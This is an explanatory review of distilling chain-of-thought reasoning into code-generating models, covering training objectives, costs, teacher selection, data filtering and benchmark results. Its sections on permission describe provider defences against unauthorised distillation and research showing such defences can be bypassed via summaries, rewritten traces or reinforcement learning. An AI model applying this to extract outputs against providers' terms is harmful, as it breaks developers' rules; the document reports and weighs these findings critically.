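# Distilling chain-of-thought reasoning into code-generating models: methods, costs and returns

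## How a code model learns to reason from a stronger one, and where the costs arise

Reasoning distillation trains a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. A stronger model, the teacher, solves many problems and writes out its working. A second and usually smaller model, the student, then trains on that working and the answers that follow it. In code generation, the answers are programs. Developers hope the student will solve harder programming problems than it could before, at a lower running cost than the teacher's. Jalilifard, Rocha and Raimundo (2025), in *Reasoning Distillation and Structural Alignment for Improved Code Generation*, give the usual motive, which is that a smaller model is faster and cheaper to deploy. Another motive is data security, since a team can run a small model on its own machines.

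Distillation may not save money. A student costs less per word than its teacher, but it writes far more than a model that answers directly, and the developer must pay upfront to generate the teacher's reasoning and train the student.

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, a bracket or a line break. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. Each token takes a pass through the network, so developers measure both computing work and prices in tokens. A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the tokens a model writes while working on a problem, before its final program.

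Here is an invented example, much shorter than a real one. The problem asks for a function that takes a list of daily temperatures, up to 200,000 of them, and returns the largest rise from any day to a later day, or 0 if there is none. An abridged trace might run:

> The largest rise should be the maximum minus the minimum. For 9, 2, 6, that gives 9 − 2 = 7, but the 9 comes before the 2, so that is a fall. The right answer is 6 − 2 = 4. I could compare every day with every later day, but 200,000 days make about 20 billion pairs, which is too slow. For each day I only need the lowest temperature so far, so I can go through the list once, keeping the lowest value and the largest difference. For 9, 2, 6, the lowest values so far are 9, 2, 2 and the differences are 0, 0, 4, so the answer is 4, as expected. An empty list should give 0.

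The program follows:

```python
def largest_rise(temps):
    lowest = float("inf")
    best = 0
    for t in temps:
        lowest = min(lowest, t)
        best = max(best, t - lowest)
    return best
```

The trace contains a wrong first idea, the small case that exposed it, a method that would have been too slow, and a check. The seven-line program at the end includes none of these steps, so a student model trained only on programs would have just those seven lines to imitate.

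Real traces ramble more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek's training data, for a ten-line class that stores words and looks up their definitions. The program appears only after a restatement of the task, drafts of each of the three methods, a question about capital letters, a walk through the example and a discussion of how to handle an empty string.

### The training objective

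In its usual form, reasoning distillation is a case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT): further training that raises the probability of given example outputs, token by token. Write x for the problem, c for the teacher's trace and y for the teacher's program. Join c and y into one sequence of tokens o₁, o₂, …, o_N. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(o_i \mid x, o_1, \ldots, o_{i-1})$$

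averaged over all the examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, state the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum to maximise. Each term measures how improbable the student found the teacher's next token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The problem statement x serves as context and adds no terms of its own.

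The loss does not depend on whether the program works. A student can reach the same low loss by reproducing a wrong program as by reproducing a correct one, so correctness has to come from the choice of examples. Each term in the sum is also conditioned on the teacher's earlier tokens, so the training examples give the student no practice at continuing from its own text, including its mistakes, as it has to do when it is used.

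Every token counts equally in the sum, so long traces dominate it. DeepSeek's 211,129 code examples averaged 7,436 tokens. If the final answer took up 400 of those, about 95 percent of the terms would come from the trace, and most of the training signal and computation would go into reproducing it. In a mixed dataset, categories with longer examples also make up a larger share of the sum. Code accounted for 26 percent of DeepSeek's examples but 36 percent of its tokens, about 1.57 billion out of 4.31 billion. General examples, such as writing and factual questions, averaged only 1,420 tokens and accounted for 22 percent of the examples but 6 percent of the tokens.

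Reinforcement learning from tests, the main alternative to imitation, needs no teacher. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) runs each program against a set of tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes the resulting signal as binary, pass or fail. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so, regardless of the reasoning in the trace. DeepSeek trained its teacher largely in this way, with 16 attempts per question. The method can find solutions that no teacher has written, but it requires reliable tests and many attempts at every problem. Wang and colleagues describe a combination of the two approaches, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, as the prevailing recipe for reasoning models.

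### Measuring success and cost

The basic score for a code model is pass@1, the share of problems that it solves in a single attempt. Models pick tokens partly at random, which makes a score from one attempt per problem noisy, so evaluators usually average several attempts. DeepSeek ran eight attempts on each problem in its main coding benchmark. A problem that five attempts solved would count as 5/8 in the average.

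That benchmark is LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems labeled by release date. It is designed to keep growing, so that evaluators can test a model on problems newer than its training data (*LiveCodeBench*, 2024). A high score on old problems may only mean that the solutions were in the training text. But each score covers only problems from a particular date range, and scores from different ranges are not comparable. DeepSeek's scores below are all for problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

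SWE-bench Verified tests a different skill. The model has to resolve real issues from software projects by changing an existing codebase so that hidden tests pass. It usually works as an agent, opening files and running commands over many steps. Progress on one benchmark need not carry over to the other. DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers directly, scored 36.2 percent on LiveCodeBench and 42.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built from the same base model by training it to reason, scored 65.9 and 49.2 percent. DeepSeek attributed the small gain on software issues to slow evaluation, which had limited its use of reinforcement learning on such tasks.

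Training costs are usually measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for one hour. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, took 512 processors about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at 2 US dollars each. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a paper on models that judge the work of coding agents, reports fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model for about 15 hours on 128 Huawei Ascend processors, or about 1,920 processor-hours. The two totals are not directly comparable because DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips, and an hour on one type of chip is not equivalent to an hour on another.

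### From short plans to full traces

Early work on code distilled solution plans, which are a few numbered steps in plain language and much shorter than modern reasoning traces. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation*, found that most models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters could not write good plans when prompted with examples. Models of this kind did write better code when given a plan from another source. Yang and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to write plans for 9,000 training examples, averaging 85 tokens each, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama on them. Because they trained only a small set of added parameters, fine-tuning took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

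The student in that experiment wrote plans, which other models received in their prompts and turned into programs. With these plans, the score of CodeT5+, a model with 6 billion parameters, rose from 26.83 to 43.90 percent on HumanEval-plus, a set of 164 Python problems. This probably overstates the benefit of the plans, because Yang and colleagues supplied a plan only after a first program had failed the tests, which gave the assisted model a second try. Comparing two sources of plans is fairer. On 178 problems that the researchers assembled themselves, the student's plans raised CodeT5+ from 20.22 to 35.39 percent, while plans from ChatGLM, a model with 130 billion parameters, raised it to about 32 percent. By that measure, a small student could already match or beat a much larger model at writing plans.

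Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code Generation Performance of Smaller Models by Distilling the Reasoning Ability*, taught a single student model both to plan and to program. They gave the teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the correct program and had it derive a plan from that, which produced better plans than starting from the problem statement. To compare the plans, they gave them to a small fine-tuned model and allowed it five attempts per problem. The model solved 1.19 percent of problems with no plan, 2.02 percent with plans derived from the problem statement, and 3.52 percent with plans derived from the correct program.

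For training, they gave the plan and the program separate losses with equal weight. They also tried joining the plan and the program into one continuous text, the format that later became standard, but it made almost no difference. A student with 770 million parameters scored 1.15 percent with the joined text and 1.10 percent with ordinary fine-tuning on programs. A student with 350 million parameters did slightly worse with the joined text, scoring 0.50 percent against 0.56 percent.

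Their main result was a rise in pass@1 from 1.10 to 2.62 percent on APPS, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems from programming competitions. Little of this gain came from training alone. The trained student scored 1.26 percent when it wrote no plan and 0.84 percent when it wrote one plan and followed it. It reached 2.62 percent only by drafting 20 plans per problem, writing up to ten trial programs for each, running those on the problem's example tests and keeping the best plan. This could take 200 trial programs per problem before the scored attempts began. So even with short plans, poor ones made results worse, and much of the benefit depended on extra computing each time the model was used.

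DeepSeek changed the scale and content of the examples in January 2025. Reinforcement learning had led its 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1, to write traces thousands of tokens long, with checks, corrections and changes of approach. The company then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. Training examples could run to 32,768 tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues had capped their student's output at 256. DeepSeek trained the students on the data for two or three passes and used no reinforcement learning on them.

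| Model | Role | LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | student | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | student | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | student | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | student | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | student | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | student | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | teacher | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | comparison | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | comparison | 38.9 |

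The students with 14 billion or more parameters clearly beat both comparison models, which answered without a long trace. Size seems to matter a good deal among the smallest students but hardly at all among the largest, where the Llama student has more than twice the parameters of the largest Qwen student and almost the same score. The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, however, because the students come from two model families and the two smallest started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which may have lowered their code scores.

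DeepSeek also tested whether the teacher was necessary by running reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, 17 points below the distilled student of the same size.

The comparison models date from 2024 and newer models have overtaken everything in the table, so the scores don't show what a distilled student achieves today. The method spread quickly, with collections of teacher solutions such as OpenCodeReasoning for programming problems. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists reasoning datasets for mathematics, code and science that range from 800 to 5.5 million examples.

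### The three bills

A team building a distilled code model pays to generate the teacher's traces, to train the student on them, and to run the student's reasoning each time someone uses it. All three costs grow with the length of the traces.

The first cost is generating the teacher's traces, including those the team discards. If only one attempt in four is good enough to keep, each kept trace costs as much as four. DeepSeek put the creation of its fine-tuning data at about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, which is a little over one cent per example. Few other teams could count on that price, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and counted only the rental value of the hardware. The figure also excludes the roughly 142,000 GPU-hours spent training DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. An outside team doesn't pay to train the teacher, but it has to buy the traces at the provider's price per token or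 find the hardware to run a very large model itself.

The second cost, training the student, rises with the number of tokens in the dataset, the number of passes over it and the size of the student. Two to three passes over DeepSeek's data total 8.6–12.9 billion tokens per student. DeepSeek's table of costs has no entry for this step. In the older work by Yang and colleagues, the plans and problem statements came to about 1.3 million tokens per pass, less than a thousandth of the tokens in DeepSeek's code examples alone.

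The third cost is generating the reasoning, and it continues for as long as the model is used. A student that has learned to reason before it answers will write a trace for every request, even the easy ones. Generating these tokens also takes longer than training on them. During training, the processor can handle all the tokens of an example at once because the whole text already exists, but in use the model has to generate them one at a time. A long trace therefore makes the user wait longer as well as pay more. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek found that GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per answer on average and DeepSeek-R1 about ten times as many, though DeepSeek-R1 also solved far more of the problems.

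If G is the cost of the teacher's traces, T the cost of training and u the average cost of one use, then N uses cost

$$C(N) = G + T + N \cdot u$$

G and T are spread over every use, so for a busy model they add almost nothing to the cost of each request, but u applies every time. A general-purpose model that needs no training has only its own cost per use. If it solves the same problems for less than u, the distilled student costs more in total, and the difference grows with every request.

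## Choosing a teacher and getting usable reasoning from it

A team can copy a teacher's reasoning only if it can read the traces and has permission to train on them. Both depend on how the teacher's developer releases the model.

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and read everything it writes, including the reasoning trace. Examples include DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds public datasets for training reasoning models, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) credit models with visible traces for making this kind of distillation possible. A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer decides what users see. OpenAI, for example, shows a summary of the reasoning but withholds the trace.

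### Permission to train on the outputs

The terms of a closed model may also forbid training on the parts of its output that users can see. Companies call this unauthorised practice adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that reasoning traces are a prime target and that the practice often breaks a developer's terms of use or licence.

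OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on November 20, 2026. They forbid using the company's models or outputs to build a replacement for those models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. The ban covers writing training examples, setting tasks, grading or ranking answers and filtering data, even when a team does this work for someone else. It can therefore affect a team whose teacher is not an OpenAI model. Guha and colleagues took their traces from open-weight teachers but used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of their code questions. A team building a competitor to OpenAI's models could not repeat that step under the new policy. The team would need legal advice on whether a small in-house coding model counts as a competitor.

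A project that relies on unauthorised outputs may also lose access to its teacher before it finishes. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company's new defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

Open-weight teachers avoid most of these problems, but their licences differ and a team still has to read them. Public datasets also need checking, because some contain text from closed models, and downloading a dataset doesn't give a team permission from those models' developers.

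### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* tests what a student model gains from its teacher's full reasoning traces. 日本時事新聞 reports the design and scores. The teacher, an Astra-class model from the top of OpenAI's range, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that users see and the other on the full traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

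OpenAI tested the students on two security benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and similar software. The budgets in the table are limits on reasoning, measured as a weighted count of output tokens.

| Benchmark | Stage | Budget | Summaries (%) | Exact traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
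| ExploitBench | after | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | after | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before | largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With a large token budget for reasoning, the exact-trace student was 8 to 10 points ahead after reinforcement learning, but with a small budget it fell behind on ExploitBench. This is probably because it had learned to write long traces and ran out of tokens before it finished, though the reported scores aren't enough to confirm this. Exact traces could therefore be the worse choice for a team that has to keep answers short.

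Reinforcement learning also narrowed the exact-trace student's advantage over the summary student on SEC-bench Pro, from 11.8 points to 7.8, because the summary student rose from almost nothing to 30.6 percent. On ExploitBench, the advantage grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) describes the exact-trace students as "generally" better after SFT, so there may have been exceptions at that stage too.

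OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells access to the models whose reasoning it hides, and it used the same document to support sanctions on foreign distillers and tighter export controls on chips. The experiment covers only one starting model and one training procedure, though OpenAI plans to test others. Both benchmarks measure security skills, so the gap on ordinary programming problems could be larger or smaller.

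Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) found in *CoT-Proxy* that students can learn a good deal without the teacher's exact reasoning trace. They trained students on a teacher's actions in long tasks and left the reasoning part of each example empty. To keep the student close to its original behaviour, they added a penalty that grew as its predictions on text it had written earlier drifted from the starting model's. When they turned reasoning back on, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher. With Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, as the teacher, a student with 4 billion parameters rose from 7 to 18 percent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty part raised the score to 35 percent.

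Kopiczko and colleagues then trained the same student using only the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The student reached 48 percent on AppWorld and went from 3 to 28 percent on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are relative to a student with no such training, so they don't contradict OpenAI's comparison. The AppWorld score with summaries rose from 35 to 48 percent when the teacher changed, which suggests that a better teacher can make up for less detailed reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found more generally that approximate traces can improve a student as much as full ones after further reinforcement learning.

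In practice, a team that needs clear permission to train on a teacher's outputs is usually choosing among open-weight models that all provide full reasoning traces. The obvious next step is to pick the one with the highest benchmark scores.

### Stronger models are not always better teachers

Guha and colleagues tested that assumption. They had three open-weight models answer code questions, built a dataset of 31,600 examples from each model's answers, and trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each dataset. The code score below is an average over three programming benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to May 2024.

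| Teacher for the code examples | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher for code, although DeepSeek-R1 is itself better at coding and leads it by 9 points on CodeElo, one of the benchmarks in the code average. QwQ-32B's student scored 2.3 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's on that average, a modest difference but several times the standard errors of 0.3 and 0.5 that Guha and colleagues report. The difference was larger in a separate comparison on mathematics questions, where QwQ-32B's student scored 71.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1's scored 64.8 percent. Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. QwQ-32B is also far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so its traces should cost less to generate.

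The experiment doesn't show why QwQ-32B was the better teacher. It and the student are both Qwen models, so its text may have been easier for the student to predict. The ranking of teachers might have been reversed with a student from another family. Guha and colleagues also used the same sampling settings for every teacher, which could lower the quality of the output from a model that works best with different settings.

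The Phi student's score of 0.5 percent on code needs a separate explanation, because weak reasoning is an unlikely cause. Its teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, is a capable 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and the student trained on its code traces still scored 52.1 percent in mathematics, close to the student of DeepSeek-R1. Another student, trained on Phi's mathematics traces, did better on code, at 7.1 percent. The student trained on code traces had probably learned to format its answers in a way that prevented the grading software from extracting a working program.

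### Rewriting traces in the student's own style

If familiarity matters, a team could keep a strong teacher's answers and replace its reasoning with text in a style already familiar to the student. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) tried this with a Qwen student. Wang trained one Qwen model, the generator, on 10,000 conversations from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest Qwen model whose terms allow this use. Given a conversation and its final answer, the generator learned to write the reasoning that leads to that answer. A second model, the critic, learned to distinguish genuine Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two then trained against each other for five rounds.

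By the end, an independent judge model scored how likely traces were to be genuine on a scale from 0 to 1, giving generated traces 0.68 and real ones 0.66. The score measures resemblance to real traces, so a generated trace could score highly even if its reasoning is faulty.

Wang then trained the same 9-billion-parameter student on five sets of 5,000 examples, using the same prompts each time. Wang tested each version on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python problems.

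| Source of the traces | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| Qwen-style generator | Claude Fable 5 | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95 | 24.60 |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.66 | 6.61 |
| Qwen-style generator | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.15 | 60.05 |

The first two rows are the cleanest test of the idea because only the traces differ. The student trained on Qwen-style traces scored 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ and 7.1 points higher on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ gap is six problems, about one standard error for a single score. Wang trained each student only once, and scores swung widely during training. The student trained on Fable 5's own traces scored 66 percent on HumanEval+ at step 600, 10 points ahead of the other student, then 34 percent at step 1,200 and 65 percent at the end. The MBPP+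 result is more reliable because the student trained on Qwen-style traces led at all five checkpoints.

It's also unclear what the first row contains. Wang calls its traces Fable 5's real reasoning but writes elsewhere that no provider releases the real trace. If the public dataset behind the experiment held summaries, then Wang compared rewritten traces with summaries and didn't show a gain over exact traces.

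The gap between 59 and 4 percent on HumanEval+ is far too large to be noise. In the last two rows, the student was trained on the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and only the traces differed. Trace Inversion, an earlier method for writing traces to fit known answers, produced traces in what Wang calls a generic voice, with numbered steps that Qwen models don't use and frequent restatements of the answer. Wang presents the comparison as evidence for the family style.

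A low score can arise in two ways, however. Let f be the share of attempts that end in a complete program the grader can run, and s the share of those programs that pass the tests. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = f \times s$$

A student model can score 4 percent by finishing only 5 percent of its attempts and getting 80 percent of those right, or by finishing every attempt and getting 4 percent right. In the first case the main problem is unfinished output rather than poor programming. Wang reports neither the share of attempts finished nor the accuracy on those attempts, but several other results suggest that unfinished output is the problem.

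Wang read the outputs of the Trace Inversion student and the Qwen3.8-Max student and found more and more loops, in which the model repeated sentences in slightly different words or derived the same results again and again. A looping model uses its whole output allowance on reasoning and never reaches its program, a failure called reasoning-trace overflow. The Trace Inversion student had also done much better earlier in training, scoring 22 percent on HumanEval+ and 43 percent on MBPP+ at step 900.

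The successful student in the last row started just as badly, solving one of 164 HumanEval+ problems at step 300, but by the end it solved 97. Training probably disrupted how the model produced answers and then repaired the damage, since it is unlikely that the model lacked the skill to write short Python functions at step 300 and learned it from a few thousand examples. Format trouble was likely in any case, because the training examples came from long coding-agent sessions, while the benchmarks ask for one short function.

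All five students retained their general knowledge, scoring within about 1.6 points of one another on each of three multiple-choice tests. Wang ran those tests with reasoning turned off, so they show only that the damage was confined to the reasoning mode. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar result for a student trained on an even mix of two kinds of examples, each labelled with its own mode in the prompt. Training on another model's outputs hurt performance only in the mode those outputs were labelled with.

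The 55-point gap is therefore weak evidence about which traces teach better reasoning. It does show that badly matched traces can ruin a student, which is useful to know before a large training run. The paper gives no score for the student before training, so readers can't tell which of the five datasets improved it at all. The paper also promotes a service that writes reasoning traces for a team's own data, so Wang has a stake in the result.

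Wang argues that the method breaks no provider's terms because the generator and critic never trained on text from Claude or GPT models. But the student trained on those models' answers, and OpenAI's policy of November 2026 covers outputs in general, so the restriction still applies when the hidden reasoning is left out.

### Small students may need shorter reasoning

The size of the student matters as well. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size but answers more directly. They also compared a large teacher with 72 billion parameters to a small one with 3 billion, neither of which writes long traces. The scores are averages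 over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Long traces (%) | Short traces (%) | Large teacher (%) | Small teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
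| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and the larger ones did better with long traces. The 32-billion-parameter student scored almost 14 points higher with long traces. Teacher size had a weaker effect. Only the students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did better with the small teacher, and both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large one. Some of these differences are tiny. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between long and short traces for the 3-billion-parameter Llama student.

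Li and colleagues suspect that small models know too little about the subject to follow a strong teacher's reasoning. Their evidence is that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics was at much less of a disadvantage when trained on long traces than the general model of the same size. If the same holds for programming, a small student that already specialises in code should cope better with long traces than a general one, but they tested only mathematics.

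Li and colleagues also found that long traces mainly changed how often the students used words such as "wait" and "but". A small student may learn to sound like a careful reasoner before it learns to check its work. In testing, they capped each answer at about 16,000 tokens and had the students always pick the most probable next token, which makes models more prone to repeating themselves. Some of the long-trace deficit could therefore come from answers that ran past the cap, as in *TraceForge*. The 7,500 examples, about a hundredth of what DeepSeek used, may also be too few for a small student to learn the long format.

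Mixing long and short traces worked better than using either alone. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 percent, against 43.4 with short traces only and 40.3 with long ones only. The Llama student of that size also improved, to 35.1 percent. Testing a mixture on a small student adds little expense, since the team already has both sets of traces. Compressing long traces is another way to get short ones, but it has its own drawbacks.

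### Running a pilot

Since the best teacher depends on the student, a team should compare a few candidates before it pays for a full dataset. Guha and colleagues used a good design for this kind of comparison, changing one thing at a time and judging each dataset by the student trained on it. A first pilot needs fewer than their 31,600 examples per dataset. With 5,000 problems and traces as long as DeepSeek's code examples, each teacher would generate about 37 million tokens, and two passes of training would process about 74 million. Based on DeepSeek's internal cost, an outside team would pay at least about $60 per teacher for the traces.

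1. **Choose three or four teachers.** Drop any whose terms forbid the planned use, and keep a dated copy of the terms of the rest. Include the strongest permitted model, a smaller one and one from the student's own family. The teachers in the 2025 experiments are now old. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a follow-up to the OpenThoughts project, tests newer open-weight models such as Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-27B. For a student with 3 billion parameters or fewer, add a set of short traces and a mixture of long and short.

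2. **Give every teacher the same problems.** Use the sampling settings that each developer recommends and the same limit on length. Record the tokens, the cost and the share of problems solved, counting the attempts that the team later discards. Then train only on problems for which every teacher finished an answer, or the comparison will partly measure which problems survived. This removes some of a strong teacher's advantage on hard problems, so note how many it alone could solve.

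3. **Put all the examples into one format.** Teachers mark the start and end of their reasoning in different ways. Convert these to the markers that the student already uses, and place the final program in a single code block. Run a few dozen examples from each teacher through the grading software before training. This costs almost nothing and might have caught the trouble behind the 0.5 percent for the Phi student.

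4. **Train the same student on each set.** Keep the number of examples, the number of passes and the other settings fixed. Long traces will still give some students more tokens to learn from, so record the totals. Save several checkpoints, and train at least one student twice with different random seeds to see how much the score moves by chance.

5. **Test the students and the untrained model on new problems.** Use problems released after the models' training data, with several attempts at each. Alongside pass@1, report the share of attempts that finished their reasoning, the share that contained a runnable program, the share of those programs that passed and the average number of tokens. If few attempts finish, read some of them, then repeat the test with a larger allowance. A sharp rise means that the first score mostly measured overflow.

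6. **Repeat the closest contest at a larger size.** Ignore any difference smaller than the gap between the two runs with different seeds. If two teachers are still close, train on three or four times as many examples from each and check whether the order holds. When it does not, or when the students remain level, choose the teacher with the cheaper and shorter traces, because a student tends to copy their length.

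## Selecting problems, filtering solutions and deciding how many traces to use

After choosing a teacher model, a team must decide which problems to give it, which of its answers to train on and how many examples to use. Experiments published in 2025 give little support for discarding programs that fail their tests, and they favour hard problems only for large datasets.

### Building OpenCodeReasoning

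*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in enough detail for another team to copy. The Nvidia researchers took questions from four public collections of programming-contest problems and removed exact duplicates, which left 28,904 questions. They released their dataset in April 2025.

They then checked the questions for benchmark problems. They matched each question to the benchmark problem closest in meaning, using a similarity score with a threshold of 0.7. Two language models judged whether the similar pairs asked for the same thing, and the researchers read the 90 that still looked suspicious. None was a paraphrase, so they kept every question.

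Guha and colleagues used a simpler check based on matching text and measured its error rate. They discarded a question if it shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark problem, or if the two texts were at least 75 percent alike character by character. They tested this on 3,092 planted benchmark questions, some reworded, and 3,000 clean ones. It missed 12 of the planted questions and wrongly discarded 1.4 percent of the clean ones.

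DeepSeek-R1 then wrote many solutions to each question. Ahmad and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to 0.6 and limited each response to 16,000 tokens. They started every response with the tag that opens a reasoning trace, so that the model could not skip its reasoning.

They kept a response only if it had a complete trace between opening and closing tags, followed by a marked code block that a parser accepted as valid syntax. They also dropped the few responses with code blocks inside the trace, because these complicate grading. These filters did not test whether the programs worked. They left 736,712 Python examples, an average of about 25 per question. Problems from the contest site Codeforces made up 36 percent of the questions but 53 percent of the examples.

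The token limit probably also acted as a filter. A response that ran out of tokens would have no closing tag, so the checks would reject it. Hard problems would be affected most because they need the longest traces. In later testing, Ahmad and colleagues found that models often could not finish reasoning about hard problems within 16,000 tokens. A team that copies this limit may lose some of the hardest examples without noticing.

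The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each trained for three passes over the data. The test was 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, with 64 attempts at each. The last column gives the scores that Ahmad and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's own distilled Qwen students.

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) | DeepSeek's student of the same size (%) |
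|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 95.4 | 64.0 | 18.0 | 51.3 | 38.0 |
| 14 billion | 97.6 | 74.4 | 27.6 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| 32 billion | 98.4 | 77.2 | 30.4 | 61.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 98.5 | 79.8 | 37.4 | 65.6 | |

In results from April 2025, the largest student scored within 4 points of its teacher, and most of the gap was on hard problems. All three students nearly matched the teacher on easy ones.

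The new students also beat DeepSeek's at every size, by 13 points at 7 billion parameters and by less than 4 at 32 billion. Factors other than better examples could explain this. Ahmad and colleagues had about three and a half times as many code examples as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's smallest students had started from mathematics models.

The programming language of the examples matters too. Ahmad and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 355,792 solutions in C++ and added them to the Python set. The 32-billion-parameter student's LiveCodeBench score was almost unchanged, at 61.5 percent, but its total on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, which require C++, rose from 145.5 points to 175.5. A team should therefore collect traces in the languages its users work in.

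### How many examples a student needs

Ahmad and colleagues built their dataset in stages, from 25,000 examples to the full 736,712, and the LiveCodeBench score was still rising at the end. They started with about 13,000 questions, then collected more solutions for the roughly 4,500 hard ones, and finally added the remaining questions. The last stage brought the largest gain, but it added both new questions and more examples, so it's unclear which helped.

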